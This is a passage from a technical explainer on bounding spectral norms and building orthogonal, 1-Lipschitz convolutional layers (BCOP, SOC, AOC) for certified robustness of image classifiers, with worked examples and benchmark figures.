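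|Σ K(a, b, p, q) · x(a) · y(b) · r(p) · s(q)|

over four complex vectors x, y, r and s of length 1, for the output channels, the input channels, the kernel's rows and its columns.

In the formula for a Fourier block, the row and column vectors come from the wave. Their entries all have size 1, so the vectors have lengths √h and √w. Rescaling both to length 1 gives a factor of √(hw) times a term that is at most the tensor norm. The spectral norm of every block is therefore at most √(hw) times the tensor norm. This bound holds for both kinds of padding and is never larger than the bound from any flattening. For random 3 × 3 kernels with 64 channels and zero padding, the true norm was 49.4, the tensor bound 51.5 and the smallest flattening bound 81.3. For 7 × 7 kernels with 512 channels, they were 315, 326 and 834.

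Grishina and colleagues also adapted the bound to layers with a stride above one. With stride s, each input pixel belongs to fewer patches, so the factor falls to √(⌈h/s⌉ · ⌈w/s⌉), where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. They rearrange the kernel to match and take the tensor norm of the result. The first layer of ResNet-18 has 7 × 7 kernels and stride 2, so its factor is 4 instead of 7. This gives a bound of 14.9, compared with 28.9 from flattening and a true norm of 8.2.

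The method finds the tensor norm by improving one of the four vectors at a time while holding the other three fixed. The amount of computation per round depends on the number of weights, not on the image size. Like power iteration, the search approaches its answer from below. It can also stop at a local maximum, and the theorem guarantees an upper bound only if the search has found the true maximum. Grishina and colleagues therefore recommend several restarts if there is no good starting point. They also give an example in which real vectors yield too small a value for the bound to hold, so the vectors must be complex.

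### Gram iteration

Delattre and colleagues devised a method whose every intermediate result is an upper bound. It starts from the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. This equals the square root of the sum of all squared singular values, so it is never below the largest one. The method then replaces the matrix by its Gram matrix, the product of its transpose with itself (with complex conjugation for complex entries), which squares every singular value. With G₁ = W and Gₜ₊₁ = GₜᵀGₜ, the bound after t − 1 such products is

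‖Gₜ‖_F^(1/2^(t−1)) = (Σ σᵢ^(2^t))^(1/2^t),

where the σᵢ are the singular values of W. Repeated squaring makes the largest singular value dominate the sum, and the root returns the result to the original scale.

For diag(1, 0.9), the Frobenius norm is √1.81, or 1.345. After one product, the second entry is 0.81 and the bound is 1.134. The second product shrinks that entry to 0.656 and the bound to 1.046, and the third shrinks them to 0.430 and 1.011. A fourth product lowers the bound to 1.001. On the random matrices that needed up to 5,000 power steps, Gram iteration always converged within 15 iterations. To prevent overflow, the program rescales the matrix in each round and restores the scale at the end.

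Unlike power iteration, this method has to store the matrix, so for a circular convolution Delattre and colleagues apply it to all the Fourier blocks at once and take the largest result. The number of blocks grows with the number of pixels, and so does the memory needed. For zero padding, *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings* (Delattre, Barthélemy and Allauzen, 2024) multiplies the circular result by a correction factor that approaches 1 as the image grows.

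They also found a way to avoid using the blocks. Apart from border effects, the Gram matrix of a convolution is another convolution, whose kernel is the original kernel slid over itself. It is therefore possible to iterate on the kernel and, in the last round, sum the absolute values of its entries to get an upper bound. For example, sliding (1/√2, 1/√2) over itself gives (0.5, 1, 0.5), whose entries sum to 2. The square root of that sum, √2, is the largest block norm over all frequencies. The amount of computation does not depend on the image size, but the kernel nearly doubles in width each round, from 3 to 5, 9, 17 and 33. In tests on random zero-padded layers, these bounds stayed above the true norm, while the estimate from power iteration was still below it after 100 steps.

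### The bill for a training run

The amount of computation grows at different rates for different methods. In this table, the image is n × n, the layer has c input and c output channels, and the kernels are k × k.

| Method | Result | Padding | Order of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power iteration on the layer | below the norm | either | n²c²k² per step |
| Fourier blocks | exact | circular | n²c²(c + log n) |
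| Smallest of four flattenings | above, if their norms are exact | either | c²k² per step |
| Tensor norm | above, if the search succeeds | either | c²k² per step |
| Gram iteration on the blocks | always above | circular | n²c²(c + log n) |

In the 2023 experiments on CIFAR-10, one pass through the training images took 11.4 seconds without controlling the norms. A penalty based on Gram iteration raised this to 31.9 seconds, one based on the four flattenings to 38.4, and one based on power iteration to 95. Computing all the singular values of the Fourier blocks raised it to about 6,750 seconds, so the full 200 passes would have taken more than two weeks.

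These times depend heavily on the program and on how often it starts from scratch. The experiment used ten power steps for each flattening. Grishina and colleagues reused the vectors from the previous training step and took only one new power step. Both the flattenings and the tensor norm then added about 2% to the training time of a ResNet-18. Gram iteration cannot reuse earlier work this way, and both it and the full Fourier method ran out of memory in their tests.

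Small errors in the layer bounds matter because they multiply in the bound for the whole network. Delattre and colleagues compared whole-network bounds with the product of the layer norms estimated by 100 steps of power iteration. The bound from the four flattenings was 88 times as large as this reference for ResNet-18 and about 84,000 times as large for ResNet-152, which has many more layers. The bounds from Gram iteration were 1.5 and 1.9 times as large. In one layer of ResNet-18, the flattening bound fell below the reference, at 2.03 against 2.05, because Delattre and colleagues had computed the flattened norms by power iteration, which can underestimate them.

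A layer that stores its weights by frequency avoids most of this computation. For the simplest layers in *Compact Circulant Layers with Spectral Priors* (2026), the exact spectral norm is the largest absolute value among the stored numbers.

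## Why should a convolution preserve length, and why is that hard to arrange?

Dividing a convolution by its spectral norm makes it 1-Lipschitz, but only its largest singular value then has to equal 1. The others may be far smaller, and the layer shrinks changes to the input in those directions. It can also shrink the gradient of the loss, which training passes back from layer to layer to find out how each weight should change. This is called gradient attenuation, and it happens because a linear layer with matrix W multiplies the gradient by Wᵀ, which has the same nonzero singular values as W. If each layer passes on 0.9 of the gradient's length, 12% of it (0.9²⁰) remains after 20 layers and 0.5% after 50.

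Larger training steps can partly make up for a weak signal, but they don't remove the effect on the certificates. Brau and colleagues explain this for two classes, where a single score F is positive for one class and negative for the other. If F is 1-Lipschitz, its absolute value at an image is a certified radius for that image. The best possible radius is the image's distance from the decision boundary, where F is zero, and the gradient of this distance has length 1 almost everywhere. If an image is at distance 1 from the boundary but the gradient of F has length only 0.12 between them, the certified radius is at most 0.12.

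A square orthogonal matrix preserves the length of both inputs and gradients. A layer with more outputs than inputs can preserve distances between inputs, but it loses part of some gradients. A layer with fewer outputs than inputs can preserve only the length of gradients. Li and colleagues point out that most layers of a classifier reduce the number of values, so usually only the first layer has to lose part of the gradient.

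### Activations that preserve the gradient

Orthogonal layers achieve little if the activations between them discard the gradient, and ReLU blocks it wherever its input is negative. In *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018) consider networks with one output, weight matrices of norm at most 1, and activations that act on each number separately, never decrease as their input grows, and never stretch distances. ReLU, tanh and suitably scaled sigmoid all qualify. The paper proves that if the gradient of such a network has length 1 at almost every input, the network can only be a linear function plus a constant.

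The proof starts at the last layer. Let wᵢ be its weights and dᵢ, between 0 and 1, the slopes of the activations before it. The earlier layers cannot lengthen the gradient, so its squared length is at most Σ dᵢ²wᵢ², while Σ wᵢ² is at most 1. A length of 1 therefore requires dᵢ = 1 for every neuron with a nonzero weight. Such a neuron always copies its input, so the last two layers merge into one linear layer. Repeating the argument merges the remaining layers into it.

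The function |x| is nonlinear and has slope 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero. No norm-constrained ReLU network of this kind can represent it, and the rescaled network described earlier produced only |x|/2.

Anil and colleagues replaced ReLU with GroupSort, which divides the values in a layer into groups and sorts each group. With groups of two it is called MaxMin and turns each pair into its larger and its smaller value. (Chernodub and Nowicki had proposed the pairwise version in 2016 under another name.) Sorting only changes the order of the values, so the gradient keeps its length. MaxMin also repairs |x|:

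1. The first layer maps x to the pair (x/√2, −x/√2).
2. MaxMin turns the pair into (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2).
3. The last layer subtracts the second value from the first and divides by √2, which gives |x|.

Both layers have spectral norm 1. MaxMin can also imitate ReLU, because the larger of x and 0 is ReLU(x).

To compare activations, Anil and colleagues trained networks to approximate high-dimensional cones, which have slope 1 almost everywhere. A perfect network would score 1. With 128 inputs and three layers, ReLU scored 0.51, MaxMin 0.87 and sorting the whole layer 1.00. With seven layers, ReLU scored only 0.60 and MaxMin 0.95. They also trained classifiers for handwritten digits with a Lipschitz bound of 10. The GroupSort network came close to this bound on the training images, while the ReLU network reached only about 8. In the worst case, about a tenth of the neurons in the constrained ReLU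 networks were active for every image, so they acted linearly.

### Which functions such networks can approximate

Anil and colleagues also proved that MaxMin networks can approximate any single-output 1-Lipschitz function to any accuracy on a closed and bounded set of inputs. The proof uses a general criterion with two requirements for a family of 1-Lipschitz functions. First, the family must contain the maximum and the minimum of any two of its members. Second, for any two points and any two values that differ by no more than the distance between the points, it must contain a function that takes those values at those points. MaxMin networks meet the first requirement because applying MaxMin to the outputs of two networks run side by side gives their maximum and minimum. Linear functions meet the second.

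This theorem limits the sum of absolute weights in each row of the later matrices, not their spectral norm. The construction fails with spectral norms because both networks need a copy of the same image, and stacking two matrices of norm 1 on top of each other can produce a matrix of norm √2. Anil and colleagues left open whether MaxMin networks with limited spectral norms can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function, though they had found none that the networks failed to approximate in practice.

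ReLU can regain this ability in a residual network. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, study blocks of the form

x − 2Wᵀ ReLU(Wx + b),

where W has norm at most 1. In one dimension, with W = 1 and b = 0, the block computes x − 2 ReLU(x), which is −|x|. The theorem about linear functions does not apply here, because part of the gradient bypasses the ReLU.

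Li and colleagues left residual connections out of their networks because the usual bound for a residual block exceeds 1. This block has a bound of 1 because it subtracts the branch and uses the same matrix twice. When the input changes by Δx, each ReLU passes on some fraction, between 0 and 1, of the change it receives. If D is the diagonal matrix of these fractions, the block's output changes by (I − 2WᵀDW)Δx. The symmetric matrix WᵀDW has eigenvalues between 0 and 1, so those of I − 2WᵀDW lie between −1 and 1, and the block never increases the distance between two inputs. With W = (−1/√2, 1/√2) and b = 0, the block computes MaxMin.

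Murari and colleagues proved two approximation theorems for single-output functions. The first allows any width and depth, but it limits the Lipschitz constant of the whole network without giving a way to constrain the first layer, which makes it awkward to use in training. The second gives explicit limits for every layer and a fixed width of d + 3 for d inputs, or 3,075 for a CIFAR image, while the depth may grow without limit. Neither theorem covers 1-Lipschitz classifiers with several scores or the usual practice of limiting the first layer's norm to 1.

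### The comparison of 2019

Li and colleagues extended the idea of preserving the gradient from dense layers to convolutions. Their 2019 experiments compared four ways to constrain a convolution, all with MaxMin:

- Spectral scaling divides the kernel by an estimate of the layer's norm from ten steps of power iteration.
- Flattened-kernel scaling makes the flattened kernel orthogonal and then divides it by the kernel's width.
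- Clipping runs 50 rounds of singular value clipping after every 100 training steps.
- Orthogonal kernels come from a formula called BCOP, whose output is always an orthogonal convolution.

They trained a small network with two convolutional layers and a large one with four, each followed by dense layers, and repeated every experiment five times. On CIFAR-10, the loss rewarded margins up to 0.7071, which corresponds to a radius of 0.5. Orthogonal kernels performed best for both networks on both datasets. The table compares them with spectral scaling, in per cent:

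| Dataset and radius | Network | Scaling, clean | Scaling, certified | Orthogonal, clean | Orthogonal, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1.58 | small | 96.9 | 43.0 | 97.5 | 45.8 |
| MNIST, 1.58 | large | 98.3 | 53.8 | 98.7 | 56.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | small | 62.2 | 48.0 | 64.5 | 50.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | large | 67.5 | 53.6 | 72.2 | 58.3 |

These figures were the best at the time for certificates that hold with certainty, though later networks have far surpassed them. A dense 1-Lipschitz network reached 62.6% clean and 50.0% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. The large orthogonal network had 64.1% accuracy under a gradient-based attack, so its true accuracy under the worst perturbations of this size was between 58.3% and 64.1%.

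Li and colleagues also plotted the singular values of the large network's second layer before and after training. Both scaling methods pushed many of them to zero. With clipping, most started near 0.5 and some rose towards 1. With orthogonal kernels, all equalled 1 throughout. These histograms fit the gradient attenuation explanation. But preserving length is not enough by itself. When the researchers froze the orthogonal kernels at their random starting values and trained only the dense layers, the large network's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 27.5%.

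Scaling can leave singular values too low. Suppose training maximizes 2a + b for the matrix diag(a, b), whose norm must not exceed 1. The best choice is a = b = 1. Each gradient step adds twice as much to a as to b, and dividing by the norm then brings a back to 1 and shrinks b by the same factor. This converges to a = 1 and b = 0.5, where the division exactly undoes each step. Clipping lowers only singular values above 1, so it would let b grow to 1. The experiments used a different version of scaling, which rescales the kernel during the forward pass and accounts for the rescaling in the gradient. This version worked better, but it still produced the many singular values near zero.

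In a second task, the networks estimated a distance between real and generated images. Every 1-Lipschitz function gives a lower bound on this distance, so a higher estimate is better. Replacing ReLU with MaxMin raised the estimate from 7.06 to 7.39 with spectral scaling and from 8.28 to 9.91 with orthogonal kernels, so MaxMin helped much more when the layers also preserved length. One training step of the large CIFAR-10 network took 0.138 seconds with orthogonal kernels, 0.113 with spectral scaling and 0.041 without a constraint.

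### One channel allows only shifts

Very few convolutions preserve length. Consider a layer with one input channel, one output channel, stride 1 and circular padding. It applies a kernel a₀, …, aₖ₋₁ to a ring of n pixels. Each column of its matrix W is a copy of the kernel at a different position on the ring. The layer is orthogonal exactly when each copy has length 1 and any two copies are perpendicular. If n is at least 2k − 1, two overlapping copies meet on one side only, and the dot product of copies s pixels apart is the kernel's autocorrelation:

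r(s) = Σ aᵢ · aᵢ₊ₛ.

Suppose the kernel has more than one nonzero entry. Call the first a_p and the last a_q, and compare two copies that are q − p pixels apart. The only nonzero entries that overlap are a_p and a_q, so r(q − p) = a_p · a_q ≠ 0 and the copies are not perpendicular. A kernel that preserves length therefore has exactly one nonzero entry, which must be 1 or −1. The layer can only shift the image by a fixed number of pixels and perhaps reverse its sign. For two-dimensional kernels, the same proof works with the first and last nonzero entries in reading order.

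Hu and colleagues state this theorem for images and use it to justify replacing convolutions with shifts in LipNeXt. Their statement omits a necessary limit on the kernel's size. On a ring of three pixels, the kernel (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) also preserves length. Its squares add up to 1, and its dot product with a copy shifted by one pixel is 4/9 − 2/9 − 2/9 = 0. The kernel overlaps the copy on both sides, and the contributions from the two sides cancel. On a ring of six pixels, the same kernel shrinks a row that alternates between +1 and −1 to a third of its length.

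The Fourier blocks explain this exception. Su, Byeon and Huang (2021) prove in *Scaling-up Diverse Orthogonal Convolutional Networks with a Paraunitary Framework* that a convolution is orthogonal exactly when its block at every frequency, whole or fractional, preserves the length of complex vectors. With one channel, each block is a single number, which must have size 1. A ring of three pixels has only three frequencies, and the blocks of (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) happen to have size 1 at all three.

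With several channels, a layer can preserve length and still combine neighbouring pixels. Take two channels u and v, leave their sum in place and move their difference by one pixel. Apart from a constant factor, sum and difference are the channels seen in rotated axes, so the operation preserves length. The first output channel at pixel i is then

½ · (u(i) + v(i) + u(i+1) − v(i+1)),

which draws on two pixels and both channels.

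### Pieces that training cannot connect

Every one-dimensional orthogonal convolution with n channels and kernels of K pixels is a composition of K − 1 such steps and one orthogonal matrix that mixes the channels. Each step moves the signal by one pixel along some directions in channel space and leaves it in place along the perpendicular directions. The number of moved directions, summed over all steps, is a whole number between 0 and (K − 1)n. The mixing matrix has determinant 1 or −1.

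A gradual change of the weights cannot alter the total or the determinant, because neither can take the values in between. Li and colleagues proved that a continuous path connects any two orthogonal convolutions with the same total and determinant. The orthogonal convolutions therefore form exactly 2(K − 1)n + 2 separate pieces. With K = 3, there are six pieces for one channel, which are the three possible shifts with either sign, and 258 pieces for 64 channels.

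Gradient descent that keeps the layer orthogonal stays in the piece where it starts, and some pieces allow a much narrower range of layers than others. If the total is zero, for instance, nothing moves, so the layer only mixes channels within each pixel, and training can't change that. In two dimensions there are even more pieces. Li and colleagues proved that there are at least 2(n + 1)² for 2 × 2 kernels with n channels, or 8,450 for 64 channels.

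They also found that doubling the number of channels avoids the problem. A single piece then contains an equivalent of every n-channel convolution that BCOP's building blocks can produce, because the spare channels change by whatever amount keeps the total constant. This requires four times as many parameters.

### Borders, strides and channel counts

Zero padding rules out exact orthogonality for any kernel that covers more than one pixel. With one channel and a kernel (a₋₁, a₀, a₁), an output in the middle of the row uses all three weights. The output at the left edge uses only a₀ and a₁, and the one at the right edge only a₋₁ and a₀. In an orthogonal square matrix every row has length 1, so

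a₋₁² + a₀² + a₁² = 1, a₀² + a₁² = 1 and a₋₁² + a₀² = 1.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives a₋₁ = 0, and subtracting the third gives a₁ = 0. *Existence, Stability and Scalability of Orthogonal Convolutional Neural Networks* (Achour, Malgouyres and Mamalet, 2021) proves more generally that only the central weights can be nonzero for stride 1, any number of channels and kernels of any odd width. The layer therefore never combines neighbouring pixels.

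Leaving out the padding does not help a layer that has at least as many output channels as input channels. The first pixel of a row is then multiplied only by the first weight of the kernel, and the last pixel only by the last weight. To preserve the length of both pixels, both weights would need size 1. A pixel in the middle is multiplied by both weights, at different output positions, so its length would grow by a factor of at least √2. Networks with exactly orthogonal convolutions therefore usually use circular padding. Achour and colleagues note that their results still allow approximately orthogonal layers with other kinds of padding.

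With circular padding, the layer shapes that allow an orthogonal convolution are known exactly. A layer with C input channels, M output channels, k × k kernels and stride S has C · S² input values for every M output values.

- If M is at most C · S², an orthogonal convolution exists exactly when M is at most C · k². The M outputs at one position need M perpendicular lists of weights, and a patch has only C · k² values.
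- If M is at least C · S², one exists exactly when S is at most k. With a longer stride, the layer would skip some pixels, and a change to those pixels would have no effect on the output.

Every layer whose stride is no larger than its kernel width meets these conditions. Achour and colleagues counted 49,152 layer shapes with up to 64 input and 64 output channels, strides of 1, 2 or 4, and kernels up to 7 × 7, and found that 44,924 of them allow an orthogonal convolution. Meeting the conditions does not guarantee a useful convolution, since a single-channel layer with a 3 × 3 kernel also meets them but permits only shifts.

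A shortcut layer used in many residual networks fails the test. It halves the resolution and doubles the number of channels, using 1 × 1 kernels with stride 2. Because it reads only one pixel in four, it computes 2C outputs from C values at each position, and 2C lists of C weights cannot all be perpendicular to one another.

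## How are length-preserving filters built directly?

Small steps that each shift part of a signal by one pixel and leave the rest in place can be combined into a trainable layer. Gradient descent updates a set of unconstrained parameters, and the program computes the kernel from them with a formula that always gives an orthogonal convolution. This method, called reparameterisation, keeps the layer orthogonal at every training step without correction.

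### The two-pixel step

A projector is a symmetric matrix P with P² = P. It keeps the part of a vector that lies along certain directions and removes the perpendicular part, while I − P keeps exactly what P removes. The kernel [P, I − P] covers two pixels. If x(i) is the list of channel values at pixel i of a row, the output is

y(i) = P · x(i) + (I − P) · x(i−1).

The step keeps one part of each pixel's values in place and moves the other part to the next pixel. The two terms on the right are perpendicular, so the squared length of y(i) is ‖P · x(i)‖² + ‖(I − P) · x(i−1)‖². On a ring of pixels, the sum over all positions includes each part of every x(i) exactly once, and the squared lengths of the two parts add up to ‖x(i)‖², so the step preserves length.

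With two channels and P = diag(1, 0), the first channel stays in place and the second moves by one pixel. Suppose the channels hold (3, 6, 2) and (1, 4, 6) on a ring of three pixels. The output is (3, 6, 2) and (6, 1, 4), and the squares of the values add up to 102 both before and after the shift. With zero padding, the 6 would fall off the end of the row and the sum would drop to 66.

This choice of P doesn't mix the channels. If P instead keeps the direction (1, 1), the sum of the channels stays in place and their difference shifts. The same input then gives (0, 6, 5) and (4, 4, 3), and the squares of their entries still add up to 102.

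### BCOP

Li and colleagues built BCOP, short for block convolution orthogonal parameterisation, from such steps. They adapted a construction that Xiao and colleagues had used in 2018 to choose the starting weights of very deep networks. Its main tool is block convolution, which merges two successive kernels into one kernel with the same effect. It slides one kernel over the other and multiplies matrices where an ordinary convolution would multiply numbers. Merging [P₁, I − P₁] with [P₂, I − P₂] gives a kernel three pixels wide:

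[P₁P₂, P₁(I − P₂) + (I − P₁)P₂, (I − P₁)(I − P₂)].

Both steps preserve length, so the merged kernel does too. For a k × k kernel with no more output than input channels, BCOP works as follows:

1. Store one free matrix with a row per output channel and a column per input channel. Also store 2(k − 1) free matrices with a row per input channel and half as many columns.
2. Orthogonalise each matrix, which makes the rows of the first matrix, and the columns of the others, perpendicular and of length 1.
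3. Turn each matrix R of the second group into a projector, RRᵀ. This is a projector because RᵀR = I, so RRᵀRRᵀ = RRᵀ.
4. Treat the first matrix as a 1 × 1 kernel and merge it with vertical and horizontal two-pixel steps in turn, k − 1 of each.

Each pair of steps makes the kernel one pixel taller and one pixel wider. The network then applies the kernel as an ordinary convolution. With 64 input and 64 output channels, a 3 × 3 BCOP kernel depends on 12,288 free parameters, while an unconstrained one has 36,864 weights.

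Step 2 usually relies on an algorithm by Björck and Bowie, which repeatedly replaces a matrix W by 1.5W − 0.5WWᵀW. This changes each singular value σ to 1.5σ − 0.5σ³. A singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.688, then 0.869, 0.975 and 0.999. The algorithm needs only matrix multiplications, which graphics processors do quickly. The singular values must not be too large at the start, so the program first scales the matrix down.

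Step 3 produces projectors that keep exactly half of the directions, which is how BCOP avoids the separate pieces that gradient descent cannot connect. With a single channel, P can only be 1, so the signal stays, or 0, so it moves. With a spare channel added, P can project onto a line in the plane of the two channels. When the line is at 0°, the real channel stays and the spare one moves, and at 90° the reverse happens. At 45° the sum of the channels stays and their difference moves, as in the example above. Training can rotate the line smoothly between these positions.

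The same idea works for n channels. If the original projector keeps r directions, the enlarged one also keeps n − r of the n spare channels, so it always keeps n of 2n directions. A network gets this freedom only if it has spare channels.

### Complete in one dimension, incomplete in two

Signal processing engineers had faced the same problem long before. A filter bank splits a signal into several channels, for example low and high frequencies for compression. A paraunitary filter bank preserves the signal's energy, so one can recover the original exactly. Su and colleagues used the theory of these filter banks to design orthogonal convolutions.

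The theory writes a kernel with matrices h(n) as H(z) = Σ h(n)z⁻ⁿ, where each power of z stands for a shift by one pixel. H is paraunitary if H(z) preserves length for every complex number z of size 1, which is the condition on the Fourier blocks at all frequencies. Merging two kernels now means multiplying two such expressions. A two-pixel step takes the form

V(z; U) = (I − UUᵀ) + UUᵀz,

where the columns of U are perpendicular and have length 1. The decomposition of every one-dimensional orthogonal convolution into such steps and one orthogonal matrix is a classical theorem about filter banks. Su and colleagues place the orthogonal matrix in the middle, with factors that shift one way on its left and the opposite way on its right, so that the kernel extends to both sides of its central pixel.

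An image needs two shift variables, z₁ for vertical and z₂ for horizontal shifts. The design, called SC-Fac (separable complete factorisation), uses separable kernels of the form H₁(z₁) · H₂(z₂), in which one orthogonal convolution handles all the vertical shifts and another handles all the horizontal ones. Separable kernels cannot represent layers that must alternate between the axes. For example, a two-channel layer might shift the sum of its channels down by one pixel, then shift the first channel to the right, then shift the sum down again. The first channel is partly made of the sum, so the order of the vertical and horizontal shifts matters, and no separable layer computes the same function, whichever axis comes first.

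BCOP's building blocks alternate between the axes, so they can produce this layer. But BCOP is also incomplete, because Li and colleagues found an orthogonal convolution with a 2 × 2 kernel that it cannot represent at that size. Boissin, Mamalet, Fel and colleagues (2025) point out in *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* that a 3 × 3 BCOP kernel can represent it, though this doesn't prove that larger kernels cover every such case.

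The difficulty is that polynomials in two variables, such as 1 + z₁ + z₂, often do not split into simple factors as polynomials in one variable do. *Paraunitary matrices* (2012) noted that the one-dimensional theorem had no counterpart in higher dimensions, and offered ways to design particular non-separable examples. Unser and Ducotterd (2024), in *Parseval Convolution Operators and Neural Networks*, likewise restrict the factorisation theorems to one dimension. Su and colleagues cite a complete theoretical characterisation in several dimensions, but practical designs have not used it. Finding a complete recipe for two-dimensional kernels of a chosen size was still an open problem in 2025, and nobody appears to have published one since.

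The missing layers may matter little in practice. In a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, Su and colleagues measured certified accuracies at radius 36/255 of 58.7% with SC-Fac and 58.8% with BCOP. The two methods leave out different layers, so if either omission greatly reduced accuracy, the results would probably have differed more. This comparison can't show whether leaving out the layers that both methods miss reduces accuracy.

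### Skew orthogonal convolution

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Skew Orthogonal Convolutions*, took a route that needs no projectors. A matrix A is skew-symmetric if Aᵀ = −A. Its exponential,

exp(A) = I + A + A²/2! + A³/3! + …,

is then orthogonal, because its transpose is exp(−A), which is also its inverse. For example, the matrix with rows (0, −t) and (t, 0) has as its exponential the rotation of the plane by the angle t.

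A skew-symmetric convolution can be built from any kernel M of odd width by flipping M in both directions, swapping its input and output channels, and subtracting the result from M. For example, the one-channel, three-pixel kernel (a, b, c) becomes (a − c, 0, c − a). Singla and Feizi proved that this procedure yields all skew-symmetric convolutions and no others. Their layer, SOC, applies the exponential of such a convolution L without computing it as a matrix. It applies L to the image repeatedly and adds the successive outputs to the original image with weights 1, 1/2, 1/6 and so on.

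The series must be truncated, and computing K terms takes K − 1 convolutions. SOC uses six terms in training and twelve for prediction, so each layer runs five convolutions in training and eleven in prediction. To keep the truncation error small, SOC first scales L down so that its spectral norm is at most 2.1, using the flattening bounds from Singla and Feizi's earlier work.

Each application of a 3 × 3 filter reaches one pixel further, so twelve terms give a 23 × 23 kernel. With a single channel, a small, exactly orthogonal kernel can only shift the image, but SOC's wider reach lets it mix neighbouring pixels. The full series has unlimited reach, and truncating it makes the result only nearly orthogonal.

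The exponential in SOC is orthogonal with zero padding as well as circular padding, because flipping a kernel transposes the convolution's matrix in both cases. The theorem that rules out orthogonal convolutions with zero padding does not apply to SOC, because its complete zero-padded layer treats pixels near the border differently from the others and is therefore not a single convolution.

SOC layers also form one connected family, because shrinking the weights of L to zero gradually turns any of them into the identity. But the family leaves out some length-preserving filters. For instance, with a 3 × 3 filter and this limit on the norm, SOC cannot shift a single channel by one pixel on an image of ordinary size.

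On CIFAR-10, a 20-layer network reached 61.9% certified accuracy with SOC and 52.1% with BCOP. At 40 layers, the figures were 54.4% and 38.9%. BCOP's best result was 58.5%, with ten layers. Gradient attenuation cannot easily explain the gap between the two methods, since both are designed to preserve length. Singla and Feizi point to BCOP's incomplete coverage of length-preserving filters, its need for extra channels, and the difficulty of optimising many orthogonal matrices at once.

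Deep networks can have low accuracy even when every layer preserves length. Su and colleagues trained a 22-layer SC-Fac network that reached 69.6% clean accuracy without residual connections and 87.8% with them. Their residual blocks take a weighted average of the input and the branch's output, which keeps the bound at 1.

### Where SOC saves time and where it loses it

In the 2021 experiments, one pass through CIFAR-10 with the 20-layer network took 77 seconds with SOC and 170 with BCOP. SOC was still slower than ordinary convolutions, taking 585 seconds per pass in ResNet-50 instead of 39. *Improved techniques for deterministic l2 robustness* (Singla and Feizi, 2022) introduced a faster way to compute the gradients, but each layer still needs several convolutions.

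*An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme* compares running times on larger images (224 × 224 pixels) in a slightly modified ResNet-34. The table gives times in milliseconds per batch. AOC is the paper's own method and builds on BCOP.

| Convolution | Training, 128 images | Training, 256 images | Training, 512 images | Prediction, 128 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 137 | 284 | 550 | 50 |
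| AOC | 239 | 354 | 622 | 53 |
| BCOP | 389 | 624 | 1,116 | 62 |
| SOC | 664 | out of memory | out of memory | 429 |

Here BCOP trains faster than SOC, the reverse of the result on CIFAR-10. SOC repeats its convolutions on every image, so its extra work grows with the number of pixels and the batch size. BCOP spends much of its extra time building the kernel, which depends only on the weights. Building the kernel takes longer than SOC's repeated convolutions when images are small, but less time when they are large. The difference is greatest in prediction, where SOC took more than eight times as long as an ordinary convolution.

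### Strides, groups, dilation and transposition

Modern image networks use several variants of convolution that the original BCOP and SOC do not support directly. The most common is convolution with a stride above 1. Both methods emulate a stride of s by rearranging each s × s patch of pixels into channels, which multiplies the number of channels by s², and then applying a convolution with stride 1. For stride 2, this quadruples the number of parameters. Orthogonalisation time grows with the cube of the number of channels, so the AOC paper estimates that building the kernel takes s⁶ times as long, or 64 times for stride 2.

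AOC, short for adaptive orthogonal convolution, builds the stride into the kernel. It relies on a case where orthogonalising the flattened kernel is enough. If the kernel is exactly as wide as the stride, neighbouring patches do not overlap. The layer then multiplies separate blocks of the image by the same matrix, so it is orthogonal whenever that matrix is. To get a wider kernel, AOC merges two parts by block convolution:

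- a BCOP kernel of width k − s + 1 with stride 1
- a flattened-and-orthogonalised kernel of width s with stride s

The merged kernel has width k. For a 3 × 3 layer with stride 2, both parts are 2 × 2.

Combining a part that widens the signal with one that narrows it generally preserves neither the length of inputs nor that of gradients. AOC avoids this by setting the number of channels between its two parts to the larger of c and M/s² (rounded down), where c is the number of input channels, M the number of output channels and s the stride. Then either both parts preserve the length of inputs or both preserve that of gradients. For example, a layer that goes from 64 to 128 channels with stride 2 has 64 channels in between.

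The other variants follow from the structure of the layer's matrix:

- **Transposition.** A transposed convolution enlarges an image, as many image generators require. Its matrix is the transpose of an ordinary layer's matrix, so a layer that preserves the length of gradients becomes one that preserves the length of inputs, and the reverse.
- **Groups.** A grouped convolution splits the channels into sets and gives each set its own kernel. The whole layer is orthogonal exactly when every one of these kernels is. With a single input and output channel per group, only shifts remain.
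- **Dilation.** A dilated convolution reads pixels that lie d apart. This splits the image into d² interleaved smaller images and applies the same ordinary convolution to each, so orthogonality carries over if the circular padding is adjusted to match.

Su and colleagues had shown in 2021 that the theory of paraunitary systems covers all these variants. AOC added an implementation that supports them together and builds its kernels quickly. It carries out each block convolution as a single ordinary convolution. It merges the small kernels in pairs, then the results in pairs, so the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the kernel's width. It runs 12 iterations of Björck and Bowie's algorithm, compared with 20 in BCOP.

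In small networks, native strides have the drawback of leaving fewer parameters to train. Strided layers hold 84% of the convolutional parameters in the small CIFAR-10 network from the BCOP experiments, and replacing them with the smallest version of AOC lowered certified accuracy from 58.3% to 49.2%. A version with more parameters restored the accuracy but raised the training time at batch size 512 from 1.13 to 1.21 times that of an ordinary network.

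In exchange, the faster code makes it practical to train larger networks. A network of the same general design with 16 AOC convolutions and 41 million parameters reached 64.3% certified accuracy, more than any SOC network in the 2021 comparison. Limited computing power may therefore explain some of BCOP's earlier disadvantage, although the new network was also trained with a different loss and for much longer.

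### Orthogonium and the figure of 1.13

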